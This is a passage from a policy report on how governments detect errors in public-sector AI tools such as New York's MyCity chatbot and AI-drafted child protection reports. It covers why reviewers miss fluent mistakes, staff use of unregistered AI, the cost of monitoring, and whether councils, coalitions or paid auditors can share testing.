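The second column lists no residents. The auditors mention that MyCity's users reported wrong answers in early 2024, but many of those users may have been readers who tried the chatbot after the newsrooms' story. In the other cases, residents had almost no chance of noticing. A flood victim can't see what a contractor uploads, and a parent who reads an inaccurate court report can't tell that ChatGPT wrote part of it.

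Regulators learned of the Victorian and NSW incidents from the agencies involved. IPC NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025), for example, confirms that the agency had advised the state's Privacy Commissioner. Regulators were more useful afterwards, because they could demand records that a journalist would not get. Auditors also tended to report problems late. New York's report came out 27 months after MyCity's launch, and the accuracy of Revenue NSW's vulnerability model had been falling for years before auditors reported it.

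Staff who use a tool every day may catch more errors than any of these outsiders. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing researchers about invented details they had caught in AI-written notes. A social worker who was at the meeting is well placed to spot such a mistake and can correct it before it reaches the case record. But interviews with staff can reveal only the errors that someone caught, so neither study shows how many false statements are now in people's files.

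The same problem limits what the four cases can show. They are known because somebody noticed the failure and an official body or newspaper wrote about it. An agency that fixed its chatbot after a weekly check would not appear in the table, and neither would one whose chatbot has misled tenants for two years without anyone realising. The cases show that particular safeguards can fail, including a manager's signature and a chief constable's assurance that his staff had not used AI, but they can't show how common failures are or whether journalists find more of them than agencies do.

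### Why reviewers miss fluent errors

The Victorian manager could find the worst mistake without the case file because the report contradicted itself. It first explained why the doll was a cause for concern, then later counted it in the parents' favour. The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's text.

Reviewers miss errors partly because they judge the thinking in a report by how well it is written. When a tired colleague writes a report, clumsy or vague passages often show where they were unsure. ChatGPT writes with the same confidence throughout, and OVIC warns that this can lead people to overlook inaccuracies. Reviewers also tend to check whether a draft sounds right instead of comparing it with the evidence, which makes omissions especially hard to notice. They may check a claim even less closely if it supports what they already think. Cooke concluded that confirmation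 bias had influenced the West Midlands force's assessments of the Maccabi fans.

Looking for signs of AI writing is not a reliable alternative. The Victorian lawyer was suspicious partly because the language was unusual, and other parts of the report had American spelling. When senior staff reviewed 796 cases handled by the worker's unit, they found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use but sometimes disagreed about whether the cause was AI or poor practice. A worker who asked a newer model for plain Australian English would leave fewer clues.

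Experiments also suggest that people rely too much on AI suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues found that the caseworkers they tested did much worse on easy questions when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The caseworkers could not look anything up, so the test was more like a review by a manager with no time to open the file than a careful review. In Colorado, officials' impressions of how much time an AI tool saved them did not match the measurements, so reviewers may also misjudge how well their own checking works.

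A review is much more useful if the reviewer has the original evidence and enough time to compare the draft with it. A manager with five hours a week to approve 60 AI-drafted reports would have five minutes for each, enough to read a short report but not to check it against a case file. The manager would do better to approve fewer reports, or to check the riskiest ones properly and disclose that the rest were only read quickly.

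Thorough checking can also use up the time that AI saves. Social care staff in Somerset's trial reported saving about 11 hours a week. If one of them produced 20 notes a week and spent half an hour comparing each with the recording, the checks would take 10 hours. It would be more realistic for the social worker to read every draft on the day of the meeting and for a colleague to compare one or two a week with the recording.

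Agencies should also record how often reviewers change or reject a draft. A rate close to zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is reading the drafts. A team can find out which by occasionally planting an error in a practice case and seeing whether the reviewer finds it. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) includes an invented example in which a supervisor spots flawed AI reasoning in a parole report and rewrites it, whereas the supervisor in the real child protection case signed the draft.

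### How AI escapes the register

An agency can't plan a review for a tool it doesn't know its staff are using. When a vendor adds AI to software already in use, there is no purchase to trigger an assessment, and an employee may think of the new feature as a better search box. Some West Midlands staff may have seen Copilot this way, and Cooke's letter calls it a search tool that uses AI. The chair of the parliamentary committee told MPs that the force had not yet authorised the use of AI, according to Hansard's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026).

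Staff also use public tools without telling anyone. Nearly 900 employees of the Victorian department, almost 13% of its workforce, opened the ChatGPT website on work devices in the second half of 2023. The department could see who had visited the site but not what they had typed. In April 2024 its chief information officer emailed them to ask for examples of constructive and safe use, and only ten replied. This is unsurprising, since the department had recently investigated a colleague for using the same tool. That colleague's team had known about the use for at least three months before the court report came to light.

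OVIC decided that guidance was not enough for child protection staff. It ordered the department to block 15 named AI tools for them for two years and to keep looking for new ones. A block is sensible where a mistake could leave a child in danger, but it doesn't cover an employee's own phone, where the department would have no logs. For lower-risk work, an approved tool with clear rules may give an agency a better view of what its staff are doing. In its 2026 guidance, OVIC allows staff to put already public information into free tools if they check the output. It also expects agencies to report any other government information that staff enter.

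The newest gap comes from staff who build their own tools. San José has trained more than 1,000 employees to use AI, and this kind of training can include making a customised assistant for a particular job. Someone in the housing department could load a few policy documents into an assistant and share it with colleagues the same day. The city would have no new vendor, contract or FactSheet to review. The assistant might be harmless while its maker uses it to find a page number, but much riskier once ten colleagues rely on it to advise tenants.

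A city that trains its employees at least knows which of them are likely to build such tools. It could ask them to register an assistant when they first share it, or when they first use it in work that affects a resident. The form would need to be very short, perhaps listing the assistant's purpose, its maker and the documents it uses. A promise not to punish people for registering late would also help, given how few of the Victorian employees replied.

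### What a small team can watch, and what it costs

Monitoring a chatbot with modest traffic mostly means reading its conversations. MyCity received just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 250 a week. At five minutes per question, one person could have read every question and answer in about 21 hours a week, roughly half of a full-time job. The chatbot's foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

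A small council could do much less and still learn something. Each month, it could rerun 30 fixed test questions and read 50 randomly chosen conversations. At five minutes per question or conversation, this would take just under seven hours. Another two hours would be enough to review complaints and staff corrections. The council could do all of this in little more than one working day a month, provided its contract gives it access to the conversations.

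| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and low ratings | Answers that annoyed someone | Wrong answers that people believed |
| Refusals to answer | Topics the chatbot should cover but doesn't | Confident wrong answers |
| Staff corrections | Mistakes that keep appearing in drafts | Errors that reviewers accept |
| Repeated test questions | Changes after an update | Problems with other topics |
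| Random sample of conversations | A large rise in errors | Rare errors and small changes |

Refusals are the easiest signal to collect because a computer can search for the chatbot's standard apology. New York's technology office used this method, or a similar one, to find that MyCity had failed to answer questions about who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The test questions should include different wordings, since MyCity's answers could change depending on whether a user typed "NYC" or "nyc". Of the five signals, only the random sample gives an estimate of the overall error rate, but 50 conversations are too few to reliably show a small increase. If the rate rose from 5% to 20%, the expected number of wrong answers would go from two or three to ten, which the person reading the sample would notice. A rise to 8% would add only one or two, which could easily be due to chance.

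Only 70 of MyCity's users rated an answer in those two months, and 50 of the ratings were negative. The technology office told the auditors that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses, while the auditors put it at 71% of the ratings. The arithmetic behind both figures is reasonable, but neither is an error rate. The office in effect counted everyone who left no rating as satisfied, which the auditors objected to. The auditors' figure probably overstates dissatisfaction, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating.

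The office also claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. It had calculated that rate by dividing by the number of prompts recorded with a response. When the auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked, the weekly rates for August fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. A team should decide what it will count before it sees any results, and include that definition whenever it reports the figure.

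It should also decide what result would make it act. For example, after one dangerous answer to a test question, it could take that topic offline the same day until a housing officer has checked the fix. New York's technology office had weekly reports in the summer of 2025 that listed inaccurate and inconsistent answers as problems to fix. The office kept the chatbot running and told the auditors that it had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing.

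## Can governments share the work of assurance?

Governments already share AI policies, forms and contract terms, but they seldom share tests of whether a product gives correct answers. This wastes effort, because many buy the same products. They could pool the testing, ask a state or national office to do it, or rely on paid auditors.

### The GovAI Coalition

The GovAI Coalition is the main network through which US governments share this work. According to its *Government AI Coalition*, the group formed because companies were reluctant to answer questions from San José staff about how their products handled privacy and data. Staff in other governments had the same problem, so San José organised a meeting in the first week of November 2023, and about 50 agencies attended. In March 2024 the group published its first templates, including the FactSheet.

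Kuehnert and colleagues report that the GovAI Coalition has over 600 public bodies as members, with more than 50 vendors also taking part. Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reported more than 900 agencies in several countries in April 2026. Agencies join by registering, so these totals are better evidence of interest than of how many members check their AI.

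According to slides by the GovAI Coalition (2025), members can copy an AI policy, a governance handbook, an incident response plan and the model Vendor Agreement. They can also look up vendors' FactSheets, watch demonstrations and reuse other governments' contracts through an online hub. Nine agencies have contributed about 26,900 pairs of translated terms in 15 languages. Of these resources, the translated terms come closest to shared test material, because a city could check a vendor's translations against terms that governments have approved.

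The slides advise each agency to find a volunteer "AI Expert", who can learn the subject through the coalition. This is realistic for a town with few staff, but a beginner may struggle to tell a good FactSheet from one that is merely complete. The coalition gives little help with this, because its reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that the answers are accurate. Each government has to interpret the answers itself, and most of the forms that Kuehnert and colleagues examined contained no performance results.

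Lack of money is one reason the coalition doesn't do more. Its board consists of officials from six cities, Colorado's revenue department and an Oregon transit agency, and San José Spotlight reports that the coalition relies on volunteers. The Packard Foundation's *City of San Jose* grant record lists $150,000 of core support for 12 months, or about $167 for each of the 900 agencies. Other foundations were interested but reluctant to fund a government-run group. In April 2026 San José's council therefore voted to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit, which the city expected to take about nine months.

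Paid staff could do work that volunteers can't easily fit in, such as maintaining a bank of test questions. The new organisation would need to be careful about taking money from vendors, because publishing a sponsor's bad test result would be awkward.

As a cheaper improvement, Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments tell each other about their experiences with products they have bought. A city that found its chatbot giving wrong answers about rent assistance could warn the next buyer by email. The coalition could encourage this by adding to its Vendor Agreement a clause that protects a city's right to share its test results.

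### What English councils plan to share

English councils also complain about repeated work. In its response to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, the LGA said that councils often have to do their own assurance and ask vendors the same questions, with no third party to check the answers. The LGA did not measure how much time this wastes, but councils have signed many separate contracts for Magic Notes, so its vendor has probably answered similar questions about data storage dozens of times.

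The housing and local government ministry has set up a team to help, and MHCLG's *Introducing Local AI* (2026) gives reducing duplication as part of its mission. For 2026 to 2027, MHCLG is funding the LGA to work on three things:

- **An AI playbook for local government**, which will help councils assess their own progress, learn from other councils and follow national standards.
- **Standard assessment templates**, which will combine data protection, equality and other requirements into one form that councils can use for any AI tool.
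- **A community of practice**, which will expand the LGA's existing AI network so that councils can collaborate more.

The template could save the most time, since councils already have to do much of this paperwork. But a form that only merges data protection and equality questions would make it quicker to approve a chatbot without measuring its accuracy. The ministry could fix this by adding one page where councils record how many test questions they used, how many answers were wrong, the pass mark and who set it.

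The trial of Minute, the government's transcription tool, gives some idea of how sharing paperwork can help councils. Wokingham, an early user of the tool, gave the other councils its data protection and equality assessments to adapt. The Local Government Association provided two advisers, held calls every fortnight and combined the councils' evaluation plans into a common framework. Of the 22 councils, 81% said the group approach was very or extremely helpful for governance, assurance and readiness. Many still needed more than a month for internal approvals. They might have taken much longer alone, but the trial had no comparison group to test this.

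Of the 25 councils selected for the trial, three dropped out, and the most common reason was a lack of staff time. Sharing assurance work might therefore leave out the councils with the fewest staff, which have the most to gain from it but may find it hardest to spare someone for the meetings.

### What 30 councils could save

Suppose 30 English councils are each considering the same housing chatbot. If each runs its own 200-question test, marking takes about 33 hours per council, or roughly 1,000 hours in total. The councils could instead share one 200-question test and add 50 local questions each. Marking would then take about 283 hours in total, with 33 for the shared test and 250 for the local questions.

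Someone also has to write and check the right answers, at about 15 minutes a question. Including this work makes the total saving larger.

| Task | 30 separate tests | One shared test plus 50 local questions each |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking the right answers | 1,500 hours | 425 hours |
| Marking the chatbot's answers | 990 hours | 283 hours |
| Total | 2,490 hours | 708 hours |
| Average per council | 83 hours | 24 hours |

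The table leaves out the time needed for coordination. Someone has to recruit the councils, agree on the questions with them, settle disputes and send out the results. The saving of nearly 1,800 hours is about a year of one person's work, so a full-time coordinator spending a year on this one chatbot would use up nearly all of it.

Pooling makes much more sense if the coordinator handles several products and the councils keep using the test. When the vendor changes its model, one team can rerun the 200 shared questions and mark the answers in 33 hours, and each council can decide whether to repeat its local ones. The group could also run tests that are too big for any one council. Finding out whether tenants with limited English get twice as many wrong answers takes about 250 hours of marking, or a little over eight hours for each of 30 councils.

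### Local rules, shared mistakes and blurred responsibility

One council's result may not apply to another, because a chatbot that draws on each council's web pages is a slightly different system in each place. An outdated page can make the chatbot wrong on a question it answered correctly elsewhere. The shared questions should therefore cover things that don't vary, such as national housing law, common myths about eviction and badly spelled messages. The local questions can cover repair times, phone numbers and the council's own rules on who gets a home.

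Each council should also repeat about ten of the shared questions on its own version of the chatbot. If that version gets several of them wrong after the chatbot passed the shared test, the council will know not to rely on the shared result.

Fifty local questions can reveal only large problems. If a council found no errors, the true error rate on local questions could still be as high as about 6%. Together, the 30 councils' 1,500 local answers would give a fairly precise average error rate, but a good average could hide a high error rate at one council with poorly maintained web pages.

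Differences in law also limit which governments can usefully share a test. Housing law is largely the same across England, but it varies by state in the US and Australia. A dozen California cities would therefore be a better group to test a housing chatbot than the whole GovAI Coalition. The coalition could still run shared tests of translation or meeting summaries, which depend less on local law.

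Sharing can also spread a mistake. If the agreed answers contain the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, all 30 councils could approve a chatbot that repeats it. Thirty separate teams would be unlikely to make the same error, although they could if they copied each other's documents. The group can reduce the risk by having officers from two councils independently answer the most serious questions, then letting every member read and challenge the answers. Sharing also means that a correction would reach all 30 councils at once.

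Keeping the questions secret from the vendor matters even more when one test could decide 30 sales, so the group should also replace some of them before each test.

The hardest problem is that each council may assume someone else is responsible. If the team that ran a shared test found a fault months later and had no duty to tell anyone, a group of councils could easily repeat Queensland's mistake with its QChat safety data.

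A short written agreement would deal with much of this. It should name the people who run the shared test, set a deadline for reporting a dangerous answer to every member, and require each council to name the official who can switch its chatbot off. Each council should also set its own pass mark based on how it uses the chatbot. Each council would remain legally responsible for its decision to launch, even though the group would supply evidence.

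### Paying an independent auditor

The LGA wants to take much of this work away from councils through mandatory third-party verification, in which an outside organisation checks a product once and public buyers trust the result. In another statement, it recommends only "exploring" the idea. The LGA also argues that verification would save time for small vendors, which now answer many buyers' questions separately. This is true if councils accept the result, but otherwise a small vendor could pay for the audit and still have to answer the questions.

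California has gone furthest towards regulating auditors, with two acts signed in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an official status for "independent verification organisations", meaning auditors the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. The second, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law must be on it, and people will be able to report auditors for misconduct.

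Neither act gives a city evidence about a particular chatbot. Under SB 813, companies can operate without an audit, and a recognised auditor proposes its own measures and methods. The auditor must report to the state every year on those methods, but does not have to report what its audits found. A city that wanted the findings would have to ask for them in its tender.

Virginia considered licensing auditors but decided to study the idea first. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a verification scheme is feasible, what it would cost and whether the state could license the auditors. The governor signed the legislation in April, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes this model. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names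 Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813. The Virginia study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. A chatbot that causes a family to miss a grant deadline would cause neither, so a scheme limited to those harms could fail to cover the most common risk from public chatbots.

The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) for an earlier version of the Virginia bill estimated that a licensing scheme would cost $1 million to start and $860,000 in its first year. The $860,000 included two staff, an advisory board and about $25,000 for each of 20 medium-to-high-risk uses of AI. Some of the $25,000 was for keeping the state's AI register up to date, so it is only a loose guide to an auditor's fee. If an audit did cost that much, it would be a lot for a small city to spend on checking a cheap chatbot, but 30 cities could share the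 cost for about $830 each.

If buyers don't pay for audits, vendors will, which makes the choice of auditor very important. SB 813 lets an auditor accept market rates from the company it is assessing, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition rules out the crudest kind of bias, but an auditor still has a reason to please a client that might hire it again. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft had a better safeguard, which would have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

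A better arrangement would let the buyers choose the auditor, even if the vendor pays. The LGA suggests that public purchasing bodies, such as the Crown Commercial Service, could check products for the councils that buy through them. Such a body could pick the auditor, show the full report to every council and recover the cost through a charge on sales. It would miss products that councils buy directly, as Lambeth did with Magic Notes, unless councils agreed not to buy anything that had failed.

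There may not be enough auditors to do this work. The LGA acknowledges a shortage in the UK, and the government's technology department is trying to fix it by training more people and encouraging more firms to enter the market. The department has also consulted on AI Management Essentials, a standard for how organisations manage AI. The LGA wants to make it compulsory across public purchasing, but a company could meet the standard and still sell an inaccurate chatbot.

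Audit firms may also recruit from councils. According to the Local Government Association, about 18% of IT posts in English councils were vacant in October 2023, and 70% of respondents said staff were leaving mainly for better pay. If the government made audits compulsory before it had enough auditors, it could expect long waits, high prices and some careless work. Requiring audits first for products that affect people's homes, income or care would be safer.

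### Peers, a central office or a market?

| | Group of peers | State or national office | Market of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GovAI Coalition | The UK ministry's Local AI team | California's recognised auditors |
| Who pays | Members, in staff time, and foundations | Taxpayers | Vendors or buyers |
| Main advantage | Knows the services and local rules | Has stable staff and can repeat tests | Can supply rare skills |
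| Main weakness | Depends on volunteers | May be promoting the tools it tests | Auditors may want to please whoever pays |
| What it needs next | A coordinator and shared test questions | A duty to publish results | More auditors and evidence on accuracy |

Peers can start soonest because they don't need a new law. For example, 30 housing managers could simply agree on 200 questions. But they may struggle to keep going, because a council can benefit from the results without contributing, and the work may stop when one enthusiastic official changes jobs.

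A central office avoids both problems by paying for the test itself. It also has more influence over vendors, particularly if it can keep a product off a purchasing list. But it has no daily contact with tenants, so it would still need council staff to write the questions and mark the answers. For a chatbot that many councils buy, the best arrangement is probably for the office to pay the coordinator and the councils to lend their housing officers for a few days a year.

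Paid auditors would then be most useful for jobs the office can't do well or shouldn't do itself. For example, they could carry out specialist security tests or check Local Transcribe, which the UK ministry plans to test on its own. Someone other than the ministry should choose the auditor.
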